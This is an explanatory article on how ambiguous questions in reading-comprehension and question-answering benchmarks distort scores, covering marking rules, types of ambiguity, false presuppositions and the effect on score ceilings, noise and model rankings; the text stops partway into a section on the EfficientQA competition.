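# Ambiguous questions in reading-comprehension benchmarks: how they distort scores and how they are measured, filtered and rewritten

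## What a reading-comprehension benchmark measures and how it scores answers

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure how well a computer program understands text. The program, now almost always a language model, reads a passage and answers a question about it. A marking rule compares the response with an answer stored by the benchmark's builders. In the simplest case, the score is the share of responses that match. This is fair if each question has only one correct answer or the builders stored all the correct answers. But some questions are ambiguous, meaning that they have two or more reasonable readings that lead to different answers. If the builders stored the answer to only one reading, a model that correctly answers another gets a zero for that question.

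### Items and their formats

Each entry in a benchmark is called an item. *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2021) surveys 60 datasets whose items all consist of a passage, a question and an answer. The stored answer is usually called the gold answer, and an item may have several.

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. In a typical item, the paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the gold answer is "gravity". To answer correctly, a reader has to see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a location.

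Items differ mainly in the form of the answer. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022) illustrates the formats with a single sentence, "Einstein was born in 1879." In the extractive format, which SQuAD uses, the model selects a span of the passage, here "1879". In multiple choice, it picks between "1879" and "1880". In the free-text format, it writes its own answer, which could be "in the year 1879" or a whole paragraph. There are also yes/no items ("Was Einstein born in 1880?") and cloze items, where the model fills a gap in a sentence.

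In open-domain question answering, the model gets no passage and has to find the answer in a large corpus such as Wikipedia or produce it from what it learned in training. The best-known example is NQ-open, which takes its questions and short answers from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, but leaves out the Wikipedia page that came with each question.

A passage often settles what a question means, so removing it can leave the question ambiguous. Ambiguity also depends on where the question came from. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote questions with the paragraph in front of them and already knew the answers. People who type questions into a search engine don't know the answer, and often leave out details that seem obvious to them. Rogers and colleagues call SQuAD's kind "probing" questions and the search-engine kind "information-seeking" questions. They note that ambiguity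 makes information-seeking questions more natural but also makes them a problem for benchmarks.

### Three ways of marking a response

Exact match is the oldest and strictest of the common marking rules. A program first normalises the response and each gold answer by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The response scores 1 if it then equals any gold answer, and 0 otherwise.

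Token-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words (tokens). It combines two fractions:

- precision = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the response
- recall = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the gold answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Two people answered the same SQuAD question with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer answer is the gold answer and the shorter one is the response, F1 is calculated from the words they share. Scoring ignores "the", so the gold answer has four tokens and the response has two, both of which appear in the gold answer. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. The exact-match score is 0. When a question has several gold answers, the response gets its highest F1 against any of them, and the benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

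Rajpurkar and colleagues also scored people by these rules, treating one crowdworker's answer as the response and the other workers' answers as the gold answers. On the test set, people scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as with the monsoon trough, rather than real disagreement about the answer.

F1 reduces this problem but penalises long answers. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of "The country is Sweden", which scores 0.40 against the gold answer "Sweden", or 0.50 if the marking program drops "the". In the same paper, changing only the instructions for how to phrase answers raised one model's average F1 on a benchmark about long conversations from 18.7% to 52.9%. F1 can also give partial credit to a wrong answer, since "30 May" scores 0.5 against "30 April".

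The third method is to have another language model mark the responses. In the standard set-up, described by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) in *Judging Against the Reference*, the judge model receives the question, the gold answer and the response, and marks the response correct or incorrect. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods with human marking on 1,288 responses from four reading-comprehension datasets. The correlation with human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of three judge models. The sample started with 200 items, but Ho and colleagues removed 39 because the gold answer was wrong, so the 0.85 describes how well a judge model does when the gold answer is sound.

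Exact match has been the most common scoring method. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring and 17.1% used a judge model. Some newer benchmarks rely mainly on a judge model. *MUDDLE* (2026), which tests how models handle long documents with distracting material, uses one for its main score and reports exact match and F1 as secondary figures.

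### The assumption that the gold list is complete

All three methods score answers as if the gold list held every acceptable answer. Exact match rejects any answer that isn't on the list. F1 gives credit for words shared with a listed answer, so a correct answer that is worded differently may get none. Multiple-choice scoring accepts only the keyed option, even if another option is defensible.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured how often exact match misjudges answers. Two models answered questions from NQ-open and two other datasets, and people checked whether 141 responses were factually correct. Exact match gave zero to 48 of the 115 correct responses and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. All of its errors lowered the score, so they don't cancel out in an average. Some of the 48 were rewordings of a gold answer, and others were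 rejected because the list of gold answers was incomplete or partly wrong.

A judge model that sees only the gold list handles rewordings better, but it can still mark a correct answer wrong if the list omits it. Feng and colleagues examined 26 correct responses that an earlier dataset had labelled wrong because they disagreed with its gold answers. Judges that had only the gold list gave these responses an average of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

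A capable judge sometimes notices from its own knowledge that the gold list is missing an answer, but a benchmark can't rely on this. Lee and colleagues replaced gold answers with wrong ones and told judge models to mark against them anyway. On NQ-open, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at this task fell from 97.6% to 64.2%, because it often marked by its own knowledge instead of the answer it had been given. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.7%. A judge that overrides the gold list may credit a correct response, but the score then depends partly on what the judge knows. Repairing the list is safer. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found gaps in its list during development, when many models kept giving the same valid synonym.

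### Validity and reliability

In measurement theory, validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Reliability is the degree to which the score would stay the same if the measurement were repeated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) connects reliability to stability over repeated tests, and distinguishes random error from systematic error. Random error makes scores vary between tests, while systematic error shifts them in the same direction each time, so a score can be stable but wrong.

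In a second study, Feng and colleagues ran each marking method twice on 998 new responses. Exact match was more reliable than the best judge model that saw only the gold list, but much less valid. It gave identical results both times, as any fixed rule must, and rejected about 82% of the correct responses. The judge model's results varied slightly between runs, and it rejected about 20% of the correct responses.

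For reading comprehension in particular, Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, adapt a framework from psychology. A construct is an abstract ability, such as comprehension, that nobody can observe directly, and construct validity is the case for reading a test score as evidence about it. They divide it into six aspects:

| Aspect | Requirement for a reading-comprehension benchmark |
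| --- | --- |
| Content | The questions cover the range of skills that reading involves |
| Substantive | Correct answers come from the intended reasoning and not from shortcuts |
| Structural | The way scores are organised matches the structure of the task |
| Generalizability | Scores are reliable, and findings carry over to other datasets and models |
| External | Scores relate as expected to scores on other language tasks |
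| Consequential | Successful models hold up in practical use, including under attack, and without social bias |

Sugawara and colleagues classify ambiguity as an issue of generalizability. In most datasets, a majority vote of crowdworkers decides the gold answer, which hides any disagreement among them. Scores become unreliable when answers are unintentionally ambiguous.

Whether an ambiguous question is scored consistently depends on which part of the measurement is repeated. Rerunning exact match on the same response gives the same score, but collecting gold answers from new annotators may change the score, because they may read the question differently. Ambiguity also damages validity, since a model that understood the text loses a point for choosing a different reading from the annotators'.

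### Four reasons for a mismatch

When a response differs from the gold answer, the simplest explanation is that the model is wrong. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a model was asked where the mother of Amun-her-khepeshef, an Egyptian prince, was buried. The gold answer is QV66, a tomb number. The model replied that the text didn't mention her burial place, and both the human marker and the judge model marked this wrong.

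In other cases the gold answer is wrong. In NQ-open, the gold answer to a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico today is "K'iche", but the correct answer is "Mestizos" (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*).

Often the two answers differ only in wording. "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" refer to the same person, but exact match treats them as different answers.

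Finally, the question itself may allow another answer, and only this case counts as ambiguity. The answer to "When does the next episode of iZombie air?" depends on when someone asks. Kamalloo and colleagues accept both 26 February 2018 and 7 May 2018. If the gold list has only one of these dates, a model that gives the other loses the point for a correct answer.

Ambiguous questions remain difficult to score even with a judge model. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that a manual check of 30 judge-model verdicts found one apparent error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the gold answer named the actress who played the girl in the 2003 film. The response said that the boy and girl have no names, which answers a more obvious reading of the question, and the judge accepted it. That verdict was wrong under the benchmark's rules, though the response is hard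 to fault.

The boundaries between these cases are not always sharp. For the NQ-open question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", "Peking" is a gold answer, but Kamalloo and colleagues point out that "Jicheng" is also correct. One could say that the question is underspecified because it doesn't name a period, or equally that it is clear and the gold list is too short.

Separating the categories where possible is still worthwhile, but researchers haven't always done so. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 6.1% of a sample of 192 SQuAD items "ambiguous", but the label covered both questions without a unique answer and items where they disagreed with the crowdworker's answer. Feng and colleagues judged the two separately in an audit of 52 questions and found 4 ambiguous questions and 11 partly wrong gold lists.

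Better marking helps with only some of the four. Kamalloo and colleagues collected 493 responses that people accepted but exact match rejected. About half were rewordings, while ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers together made up 14%. InstructGPT, an early judge model, cut the 493 failures to 149, mostly by recognising rewordings. It did little better than exact match on the ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers.

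## Why a question can have several defensible answers

A question that looks clear may still have two correct answers, and better marking can't settle what it means. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced AmbigNQ, a dataset containing thousands of real cases. Its annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to questions from NQ-open. In a random sample of 100 items, Min and colleagues found six types of ambiguity.

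### Six types in AmbigNQ

The most common type, at 39%, is an ambiguous reference to an event. One user asked "What season does meredith and derek get married in grey's anatomy?" The couple marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, and either could count as getting married.

In 27% of the items, the question is ambiguous because it asks about a property that people can measure in more than one way. The answer to "How many episode in seven deadly sins season 2?" is 25 or 26, depending on whether the count includes a bonus episode made for video.

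Ambiguous references to entities make up 23% of cases. For example, "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" could be about either of two American football players, Clay Matthews Jr., who has 69.5 sacks, or Clay Matthews III, who has 91.5.

Sometimes it's clear what the question is about but not what type of answer the user wants (16%). For "Who sings the song what a beautiful name it is?", the answer could be the group (Hillsong Live) or the lead singer (Brooke Ligertwood).

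The answers to another 13% depend on time. The answer to "When does the new family guy season come out?" was 27 September in 2015, 25 September in 2016 and 1 October in 2017. Such a list can keep growing, so Min and colleagues told annotators to cover at most the three most recent events before 2018. A later dataset, SituatedQA, focuses on questions whose answers vary with time or place.

The remaining 3% combine several questions. For example, "Who was british pm and viceroy during quit india movement?" has two answers, Winston Churchill as prime minister and Victor Hope as viceroy.

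These shares add up to 121% because a question can belong to more than one type. For example, "Who has the most home runs in the home run derby?" is ambiguous in two ways. Home Run Derby is both an annual contest and a television show, and the annotators answered Joc Pederson for the contest and Mickey Mantle for the show. The contest record also changes over time, and the gold answer in NQ-open is a third player, Todd Frazier.

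### Four linguistic types

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, classify questions by what the wording leaves open. They call all such questions underspecified and distinguish four types:

- Missing components: "Ok Google, what's the capital?" doesn't name a country or region.
- Undetermined words or references: in "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?", the Giants could be the football team or the baseball team.
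- Undetermined perspective or granularity: "When was the First World War broke out?" could refer to the political or the military outbreak.
- Undetermined standard or preference: "Recommend the best smartwatches available in 2023" doesn't explain what makes a watch the best.

Ambiguity of perspective or granularity is the hardest of these to recognise. The phrase "broke out" has one general meaning, whereas "the Giants" can refer to two separate teams. The sentence is also complete, unlike the question about the capital, which leaves out necessary information. And its possible interpretations are few and widely recognised, whereas people can rank smartwatches by any number of standards.

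Huang and colleagues don't match their types to the six in AmbigNQ, but their definitions suggest a rough correspondence:

| Type in AmbigNQ | Closest linguistic type | Where the match is poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event references | Perspective or granularity | If two unrelated events fit the description, the problem is reference |
| Properties | Perspective or granularity | A property such as "richest" also needs a standard |
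| Entity references | Words or references | Close match |
| Answer types | Perspective or granularity | A group and its singer are also separate entities |
| Time-dependency | Missing components | A word such as "new" refers to the time of asking, which makes it a matter of reference |
| Multiple sub-questions | None | All the words are clear, but the question asks for two things |

Three of the AmbigNQ types, including the two most common, fall mainly under perspective or granularity. So when a search question is ambiguous, every word in it often still has a clear general meaning.

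AmbigNQ has no separate type for questions that leave a standard undetermined. One likely reason is that annotators could skip questions that were "too subjective or too ambiguous". Min and colleagues give "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?" as an example. The shares for the six types therefore describe only questions whose ambiguity annotators could resolve, and probably understate how often search users ask vague ones.

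The two lists also differ because AmbigNQ's annotators looked for competing answers and then edited the question to separate them, while Huang and colleagues started from the wording. They avoided AmbigNQ for most of their data because its annotators had applied inconsistent thresholds and its notion of ambiguity was much finer and depended on knowledge of the subject.

### Ambiguity that appears only after research

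"When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two defensible answers because "come out" could refer to the film's premiere or its release in cinemas. According to the Wikipedia article that Min and colleagues quote, the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British and American cinemas on 16 November. The ambiguity depends on these facts as well as the wording, since there would be only one answer if both events had happened on the same day. Someone who doesn't know about the premiere has no reason to suspect a second answer.

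Min and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise ambiguous questions from their wording alone, without reading any evidence. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common label. The classifier used BERT, a language model from 2018, and a current model would have far more knowledge to draw on. Still, the small gain suggests that the wording does little to help a reader who doesn't know the subject recognise an ambiguous question.

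The same system also tried to rewrite ambiguous questions without looking anything up. For "Where was snow white and the huntsman filmed?", it produced one question about filming in 2017 and another about the first season of the TV series. *Snow White and the Huntsman* is a 2012 film. The annotators, who had read about the film, instead wrote separate questions for the beach scenes (Marloes Sands Beach), the castle (Gateholm island) and the principal photography (United Kingdom).

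*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates questions that are visibly defective from well-formed questions whose ambiguity is apparent only to readers who know the subject. Examples of the first kind, taken from a log of web searches, are "who sings this" and "what is the". An example of the second is "What is the capital of Georgia?", which is ambiguous to anyone who knows that Georgia is both a country and an American state. When Lee, Park and colleagues relabelled 1,679 questions from AmbigNQ, they found 414 of the second kind and none of the first.

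### How collection methods create ambiguity

Search engine users can't rule out readings they have never heard of. A fan who knows of only one Clay Matthews has no reason to add "Jr." or "III". In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) call questions underspecified by definition, because users are looking for information they don't have.

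Writers who can see the passage have a different problem. They know exactly what they mean and leave out what the passage makes obvious. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, labelled 500 random SQuAD questions by how much context a reader needs to understand them:

| Context needed | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4% | |
| The article's title | 22.6% | "What individual is the school named after?" (from the article on Harvard University) |
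| The paragraph | 10.0% | "What was the first step in the reforms?" |

None of this matters if the reader has the paragraph, but a few SQuAD questions are odd even then. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) cites "Who else did Luther use violent rhetoric towards?" "Else" only makes sense if an earlier question or remark has named someone, but each SQuAD question stands alone.

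Ambiguity gets worse when researchers reuse the questions without the text, as Lee, Chang and Toutanova did to create NQ-open. They converted SQuAD similarly. In one of the resulting questions, the reader must name another motoring club that "chose to simplify the divide", without being told what the divide is. Clark and Gardner estimate that about a third of SQuAD questions lose context they need when the text is removed.

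For Natural Questions, it's debatable whether removing the page creates the ambiguity or only exposes it. One user asked in what year the US hockey team won the Olympics, and the gold answers are 1960 and 1980, when the men's ice hockey team won. The women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and field hockey is also an Olympic sport. The Wikipedia pages attached to the question are about the men's ice hockey team, so they seem to establish which team is meant. But Boyd-Graber and Börschinger argue that the question was ambiguous all along and that the search engine resolved it arbitrarily by retrieving those pages.

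They are right about the question, but a benchmark item also includes the page if the model receives it. With the page, a model has good evidence for which team to choose, so marking "1998" wrong is reasonable. NQ-open removes the page but keeps the gold answers that annotators found with its help, so a model has to guess which page the search engine returned.

Automatic question writing can also remove necessary details. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) classifies as ambiguous 59% of the questions in E-VQA and 47% of those in InfoSeek, two benchmarks of questions about pictures. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could refer to height or diameter, and "When is the mating period?" could refer to a season, a month or an age. The paper attributes this ambiguity mainly to templates and automatic conversion of database entries into questions,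 which drop the qualifiers needed to identify a single answer.

Finally, some datasets contain questions meant to have no answer. For SQuAD 2.0, described in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), crowdworkers wrote questions that looked answerable from the paragraph but weren't. A model scores on these questions only if it declines to answer. The workers saw existing SQuAD questions for inspiration, and according to *I Could've Asked That* (2024), they either altered valid questions or wrote new ones about related topics.

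Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected 100 of these questions and found that 21% changed a name, number or date, 20% used an antonym, and 9% added or removed a negation. A question changed in this way can still be sensible. For example, one paragraph mentions a sea-level projection from a third assessment report, and the question asks for the projection in the fourth, which exists but is not in that paragraph.

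Other questions make no sense with any passage. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, calls them "entity salad" and found that they made up 21.3% of 230 unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions. An example is "What infinite hierarchy implies that the graph isomorphism problem s NQ-complete?" (the real term is "NP-complete"). These questions have no reasonable reading, so they aren't ambiguous, and declining to answer is correct. The scoring problem comes from questions that are labeled unanswerable but do have an answer. They made up 7% of the sample that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected and 10.9% of Yatskar's, and a model that finds the answer gets a zero.

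### Different answers that are all true

A question can have several correct answers under a single reading. Asked where the Colosseum is, one person might answer "Rome" and another "Italy", even though both understood the question the same way. Lee, Park and colleagues therefore propose that a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single reading. By this test, the Colosseum question is unambiguous, but "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia.

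Lee, Park and colleagues treat two answers as belonging to one reading if a response could include both without making either one wrong, irrelevant or misleading. This covers answers that form a list, differ in level of detail or describe different aspects of the same thing. AmbigNQ labels "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" ambiguous because annotators gave a peak, a state and a country, but Lee, Park and colleagues count it as clear. They moved 206 questions from ambiguous to unambiguous, about a third of those that AmbigNQ had marked ambiguous in their sample. They moved only 15 the other way, because the original annotators had missed a competing reading.

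The test would remove much of what AmbigNQ calls ambiguity of answer type, since a band and its vocalist count as two aspects of one performance. It would also remove the question about the prime minister and the viceroy, and lower the 59% reported for E-VQA, because 27.5 percentage points of that figure come from missing spatial detail, such as whether to give an animal's habitat as "North America" or "United States".

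Whether a question is ambiguous can itself be debatable. Lee, Park and colleagues count "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" as ambiguous because the characters appeared in a short in April 1987 and their own prime-time show began in December 1989. Yet a single response could give both dates without misleading anyone, and the same is true of the question about the Harry Potter film. When two of the researchers labelled 150 questions independently, they agreed on 88% of them.

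The test helps decide when a system should ask the user what they meant, but it is not enough for a benchmark. If the gold list for the Colosseum question contains only "Rome", exact match gives "Italy" a zero, although nobody misread the question. The gold list is incomplete, and adding the missing answers fixes the problem without changing the question.

### Vague standards

The Natural Questions benchmark includes the question "Who is the richest club in the championship?", which Huang and colleagues use in the title of their paper. It doesn't specify which championship, what counts as rich, or when. The gold answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered Leicester City. In English football, "the Championship" is the second division, and Manchester City play in the first, so GPT-4o's answer may well reflect a more literal reading of the question than the annotator's.

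Even if the question named the league and the year, "richest" would still be ambiguous. A club could be the richest by revenue, squad value or its owner's fortune, and these measures may give different answers. Only one club can be the richest, so the answers conflict, and a marker needs to know the measure to choose between them.

Researchers disagree about how to classify requests for recommendations. Huang and colleagues treat a request for the best smartwatches as underspecified. Lee, Park and colleagues classify "How should I organize my desk?" as unambiguous, because different pieces of advice can all be good. By that reasoning, several smartwatch recommendations could also all be good. The disagreement has little effect on scoring, since neither request suits a short list of gold answers. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) found a similar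 question in Natural Questions, "what is the perfect height for a model", which all five annotators had left without an answer.

### False presuppositions

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted. "I love my hedgehog" presupposes that the speaker has a hedgehog. Questions have presuppositions too, and if one is false, no direct answer is correct. Kim and colleagues report that in January 2021, Google answered "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with Thomas Edison. Edison wasn't a linguist, but the answer didn't correct the question's false presupposition.

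Kim and colleagues adopt the view, which linguists dispute, that a phrase with "the" presupposes two things: that something fits the description, and that only one such thing is relevant in the context. On this view, a question has a false presupposition when nothing fits the description, as with "the stock symbol for Mars candy" (Mars isn't publicly traded), and an ambiguous reference when too many things fit, as with "the Giants". Similarly, the prompt for checking questions in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) lists the existence of "a clear and single answer" among a question's assumptions.

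Ambiguous questions are still worth separating from questions with false presuppositions because they need different repairs. An ambiguous question needs more detail or more gold answers, while a question with a false presupposition needs a correction, such as "Mars has no stock symbol". A scorer would mark that correction wrong if the gold list contained only direct answers.

How common false presuppositions are depends on the source of the questions. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, found them in 25% of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. By the same definition, they put the share in Natural Questions below 5%, probably because its builders filtered the questions heavily. Kim and colleagues attribute about 21% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions to failed presuppositions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 5%, because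 it covers only unanswerable questions. They also counted a presupposition as failed if the attached page didn't confirm it, even if it was true. Their sample contained only questions for which all five annotators had found no answer, which NQ-open leaves out.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether the asker made a false assumption. One Reddit user asked "How do executives hold board of director positions at multiple fortune 500 companies?" The most popular reply explained that boards meet only occasionally. The user may have mistakenly believed that a board seat is a full-time job, or may simply have wanted to know how executives manage their time. Both readings are reasonable, and Yu and colleagues list this question among the cases that divided their annotators.

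### Rare readings

Almost any question can be read a second way if someone tries hard enough. In AmbigNQ, "Who did the artwork for pink floyd's wall?" has two answers, Gerald Scarfe for the album cover and Peter Biziou for the cinematography of the 1982 film, but few people would call cinematography "artwork". A less far-fetched example is the question of who plays the White Queen in *Alice Through the Looking Glass*. Most people who ask this probably want Anne Hathaway, who plays her as an adult, but Amelia Crouch plays her as a child.

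Boyd-Graber and Börschinger say that deciding which readings of a question are reasonable is a matter of judgment, and that computers, lacking common sense, might find ambiguity where people wouldn't. If annotators include every reading that the words allow, they will count more questions as ambiguous, but many of the extra questions would cause no trouble in practice because nearly everyone would read them the same way.

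Min and colleagues provide a little evidence on how often one reading is the obvious one. They looked at 15 questions with several valid answers where their model had given just one of them. In four cases, the model's answer was arguably the most likely one, as when a song has a famous performer and a little-known songwriter. In the other 11, they found it hard to argue for one answer over another.

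## How ambiguous questions distort scores and rankings

Some simple algebra shows how much a model's choice between readings can change its benchmark score.

### The expected score

The calculation needs three quantities:

- a = the share of questions that are ambiguous
- p = the chance that the model answers correctly under the reading it has chosen
- m = the chance that it has chosen the reading behind the gold answer

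Clear questions make up 1 − a of the benchmark, and on these the model scores p. On an ambiguous question it has to choose the annotators' reading and also answer correctly, so it scores p × m. Together:

score = (1 − a)p + apm = p[1 − a(1 − m)]

Suppose half the questions are ambiguous, roughly the share that AmbigNQ's annotators found. A model that is right 90% of the time under its own reading, and picks the gold reading for 60% of the ambiguous questions, scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 72%. An equally accurate model that picks the gold reading for only half of them scores 67.5%, which puts it 4.5 points behind on a leaderboard.

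The table gives the score of a model with p = 0.9 for other values.

| Share of ambiguous questions | m = 0.5 | m = 0.6 | m = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 89.6% |
| 20% | 81.0% | 82.8% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The distortion therefore depends on how evenly readers split between the readings, as well as on how many questions are ambiguous. If nearly everyone reads a question the same way, as with the artwork for Pink Floyd's *The Wall*, m is close to 1 and the second reading barely lowers scores. A benchmark in which 20% of the questions have two equally likely readings distorts scores more than one in which 50% have a far-fetched second reading.

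The formula assumes that the gold list covers one reading and that a response following any other reading scores zero. It also assumes that the model gives a single answer and is equally accurate on clear and ambiguous questions and under every reading. None of these assumptions holds in real benchmarks. When several annotators answer each question, the gold list may cover more than one reading, and m becomes the chance of choosing any of them. The usual reading of a question is probably also better documented than a rare one, so p may be higher for models that choose it. The formula also leaves out correct answers worded differently from the gold answers, which exact match rejects on clear questions too.

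### A lower ceiling

A perfect reader has p = 1, so its expected score is 1 − a(1 − m). If half the questions are ambiguous (a = 0.5) and m = 0.6, the maximum expected score is 80%. Anyone who assumed a maximum of 100% would conclude that the perfect reader fails on a fifth of the questions.

If m is the same for every model, the formula multiplies all scores by the same factor. The lower ceiling makes absolute scores misleading and shrinks the gaps between models, but it doesn't change their expected ranking.

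The UK Health Security Agency estimated such a ceiling for PubHealthBench, a benchmark of 8,090 multiple-choice questions about British public-health guidance. It tests knowledge rather than reading, since models don't see the guidance, but the same reasoning applies. Experts reviewed 800 of the questions, from which Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Healthy LLMs?* that 5.5% are ambiguous or invalid (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 7.3%). In most of these, one of the six "wrong" options was as good as the keyed answer. A model that knows the subject then has to guess between two good options, so m is about 0.5 and the ceiling is 1 − 0.055 × 0.5, or about 97%.

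Models averaged 60% on the faulty questions, slightly better than the 50% a perfect reader would average by guessing between two equally good options. The keyed option was therefore probably still the more attractive one in many cases. Putting 60% into the formula gives a ceiling of 97.8%. The difference is small, but it matters for strong models. GPT-4.5, the best of the 24 models, scored 92.9% on the reviewed questions and 94.2% on the valid ones alone, so the faulty questions account for a noticeable part of its apparent errors. This problem also motivates "platinum" benchmarks, cleaned versions of older tests on which any remaining error should come from the model rather than the question.

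### More noise

Ambiguous questions add luck to scores. Two models with the same m will choose the gold reading on different questions, and one may happen to do so more often on a particular test.

By the formula, a model with p = 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points on 1,000 clear questions. This is the typical difference between its score on one random set of questions and its long-run average. If half the questions are ambiguous and m = 0.6, the standard error rises to 1.3 points and the expected gap between a better and a worse model shrinks by a fifth. A benchmark then needs almost three times as many questions to tell the two models apart with the same confidence. This estimate assumes that the models choose their readings independently. If they tend to choose the same readings, they get the same questions wrong and part of the noise cancels out.

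Boyd-Graber and Börschinger simulated the more general problem of questions that don't help to separate systems. They gave two simulated systems slightly different accuracies and looked for the smallest test on which the better one wins 95% of the time. If every question can separate the systems, 2,500 questions are enough. If three quarters of the questions are too easy, too hard or wrongly annotated, the test needs 15,000. Both numbers depend on how far apart the two systems are and how close their accuracy is to 50%.

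Ambiguous questions are only some of the useless three quarters, so the comparison does not measure ambiguity alone. The figure of 15,000 is higher than the method seems to imply. The simulation multiplies the size of the test by the share of useful questions, so a test where only a quarter are useful should need four times as many, or 10,000. Either way, a benchmark's builders may get more from checking a few thousand questions carefully than from collecting many more.

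Rankings also depend on which questions are faulty, because only questions that some systems get right and others get wrong separate the systems. An error in a question that every system would otherwise answer correctly lowers all their scores equally. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger suspect that annotation errors are more common in the questions that separate systems, because people and computers sometimes struggle with the same questions. They compare two imaginary datasets, each with 16% of its annotations wrong, and show that finding the better system takes a much larger test set when the errors fall mostly on those questions.

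### Bias towards shared assumptions

One model led by 4.5 points in the first example because it agreed with the annotators more often, not because of the ceiling or luck. In general, the scores of two equally competent models differ by p × a × (the difference in m). To match its rival's score, the model with m = 0.5 would have to be right 96% of the time under its chosen readings, compared with 90% for the rival. A larger benchmark reduces noise but doesn't reduce this advantage.

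Boyd-Graber and Börschinger say that ambiguous questions give a bonus to systems that make the same assumptions as the dataset. In Natural Questions, a system gets this bonus if it takes "the us hockey team" to mean the men's ice hockey team. Asked "when did Michigan last win the championship", someone could answer 2014, when Michigan State won the women's cross-country championship, and lose the point because the expected answer is for a different university, sport and gender. A person playing a quiz would complain, but a model can't, so researchers who see only the scores may treat the annotators' assumptions as part of question answering and build systems that adopt them.

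A model can learn those assumptions from a benchmark's training questions, since the same annotators usually answered both the training and test questions. This could be a real skill for a system that will serve similar users, because guessing what people usually mean is part of answering them. It is a problem when the assumptions are arbitrary, or when someone uses the scores to compare models' reading ability.

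An extreme case comes from benchmarks for reward models, which are models trained to score the responses of other models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) measured how often models agree with labels that are probably wrong. One highly ranked reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of them, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have seen some of the answers in training, since its 40 million training examples came from public datasets that overlap with the benchmarks' sources, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Most of these labels are errors, not defensible readings, but they affect rankings in the same way, because a model gains points by matching the annotators where a better judge would disagree with them.

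In PubHealthBench, a few ambiguous questions decided the order of two OpenAI models. On all 760 reviewed questions, GPT-4.1 beat o1 by 92.2% to 91.8%. With the 42 faulty questions removed, o1 led by 93.3% to 93.0%. GPT-4.1 matched the answer key on five more of the faulty questions than o1 did, while o1 got two more of the valid questions right. These differences are too small to show whether GPT-4.1 shares the assumptions of the question writer (itself a language model) or was lucky. A difference of two or three questions in 760 is also no reason to prefer either model.

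### The EfficientQA competition

*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed comparison of automatic and human marking on ambiguous questions. The competing systems are long out of date, but few later studies have had people mark so many systems on the same questions.

The organisers asked teams to build open-domain question-answering systems, in most tracks under a strict limit on file size. They collected a new test set in the same way as Natural Questions and kept it hidden. Each question had up to five gold answers, and the official score was exact match. Three human raters then judged each of the leading systems' answers.

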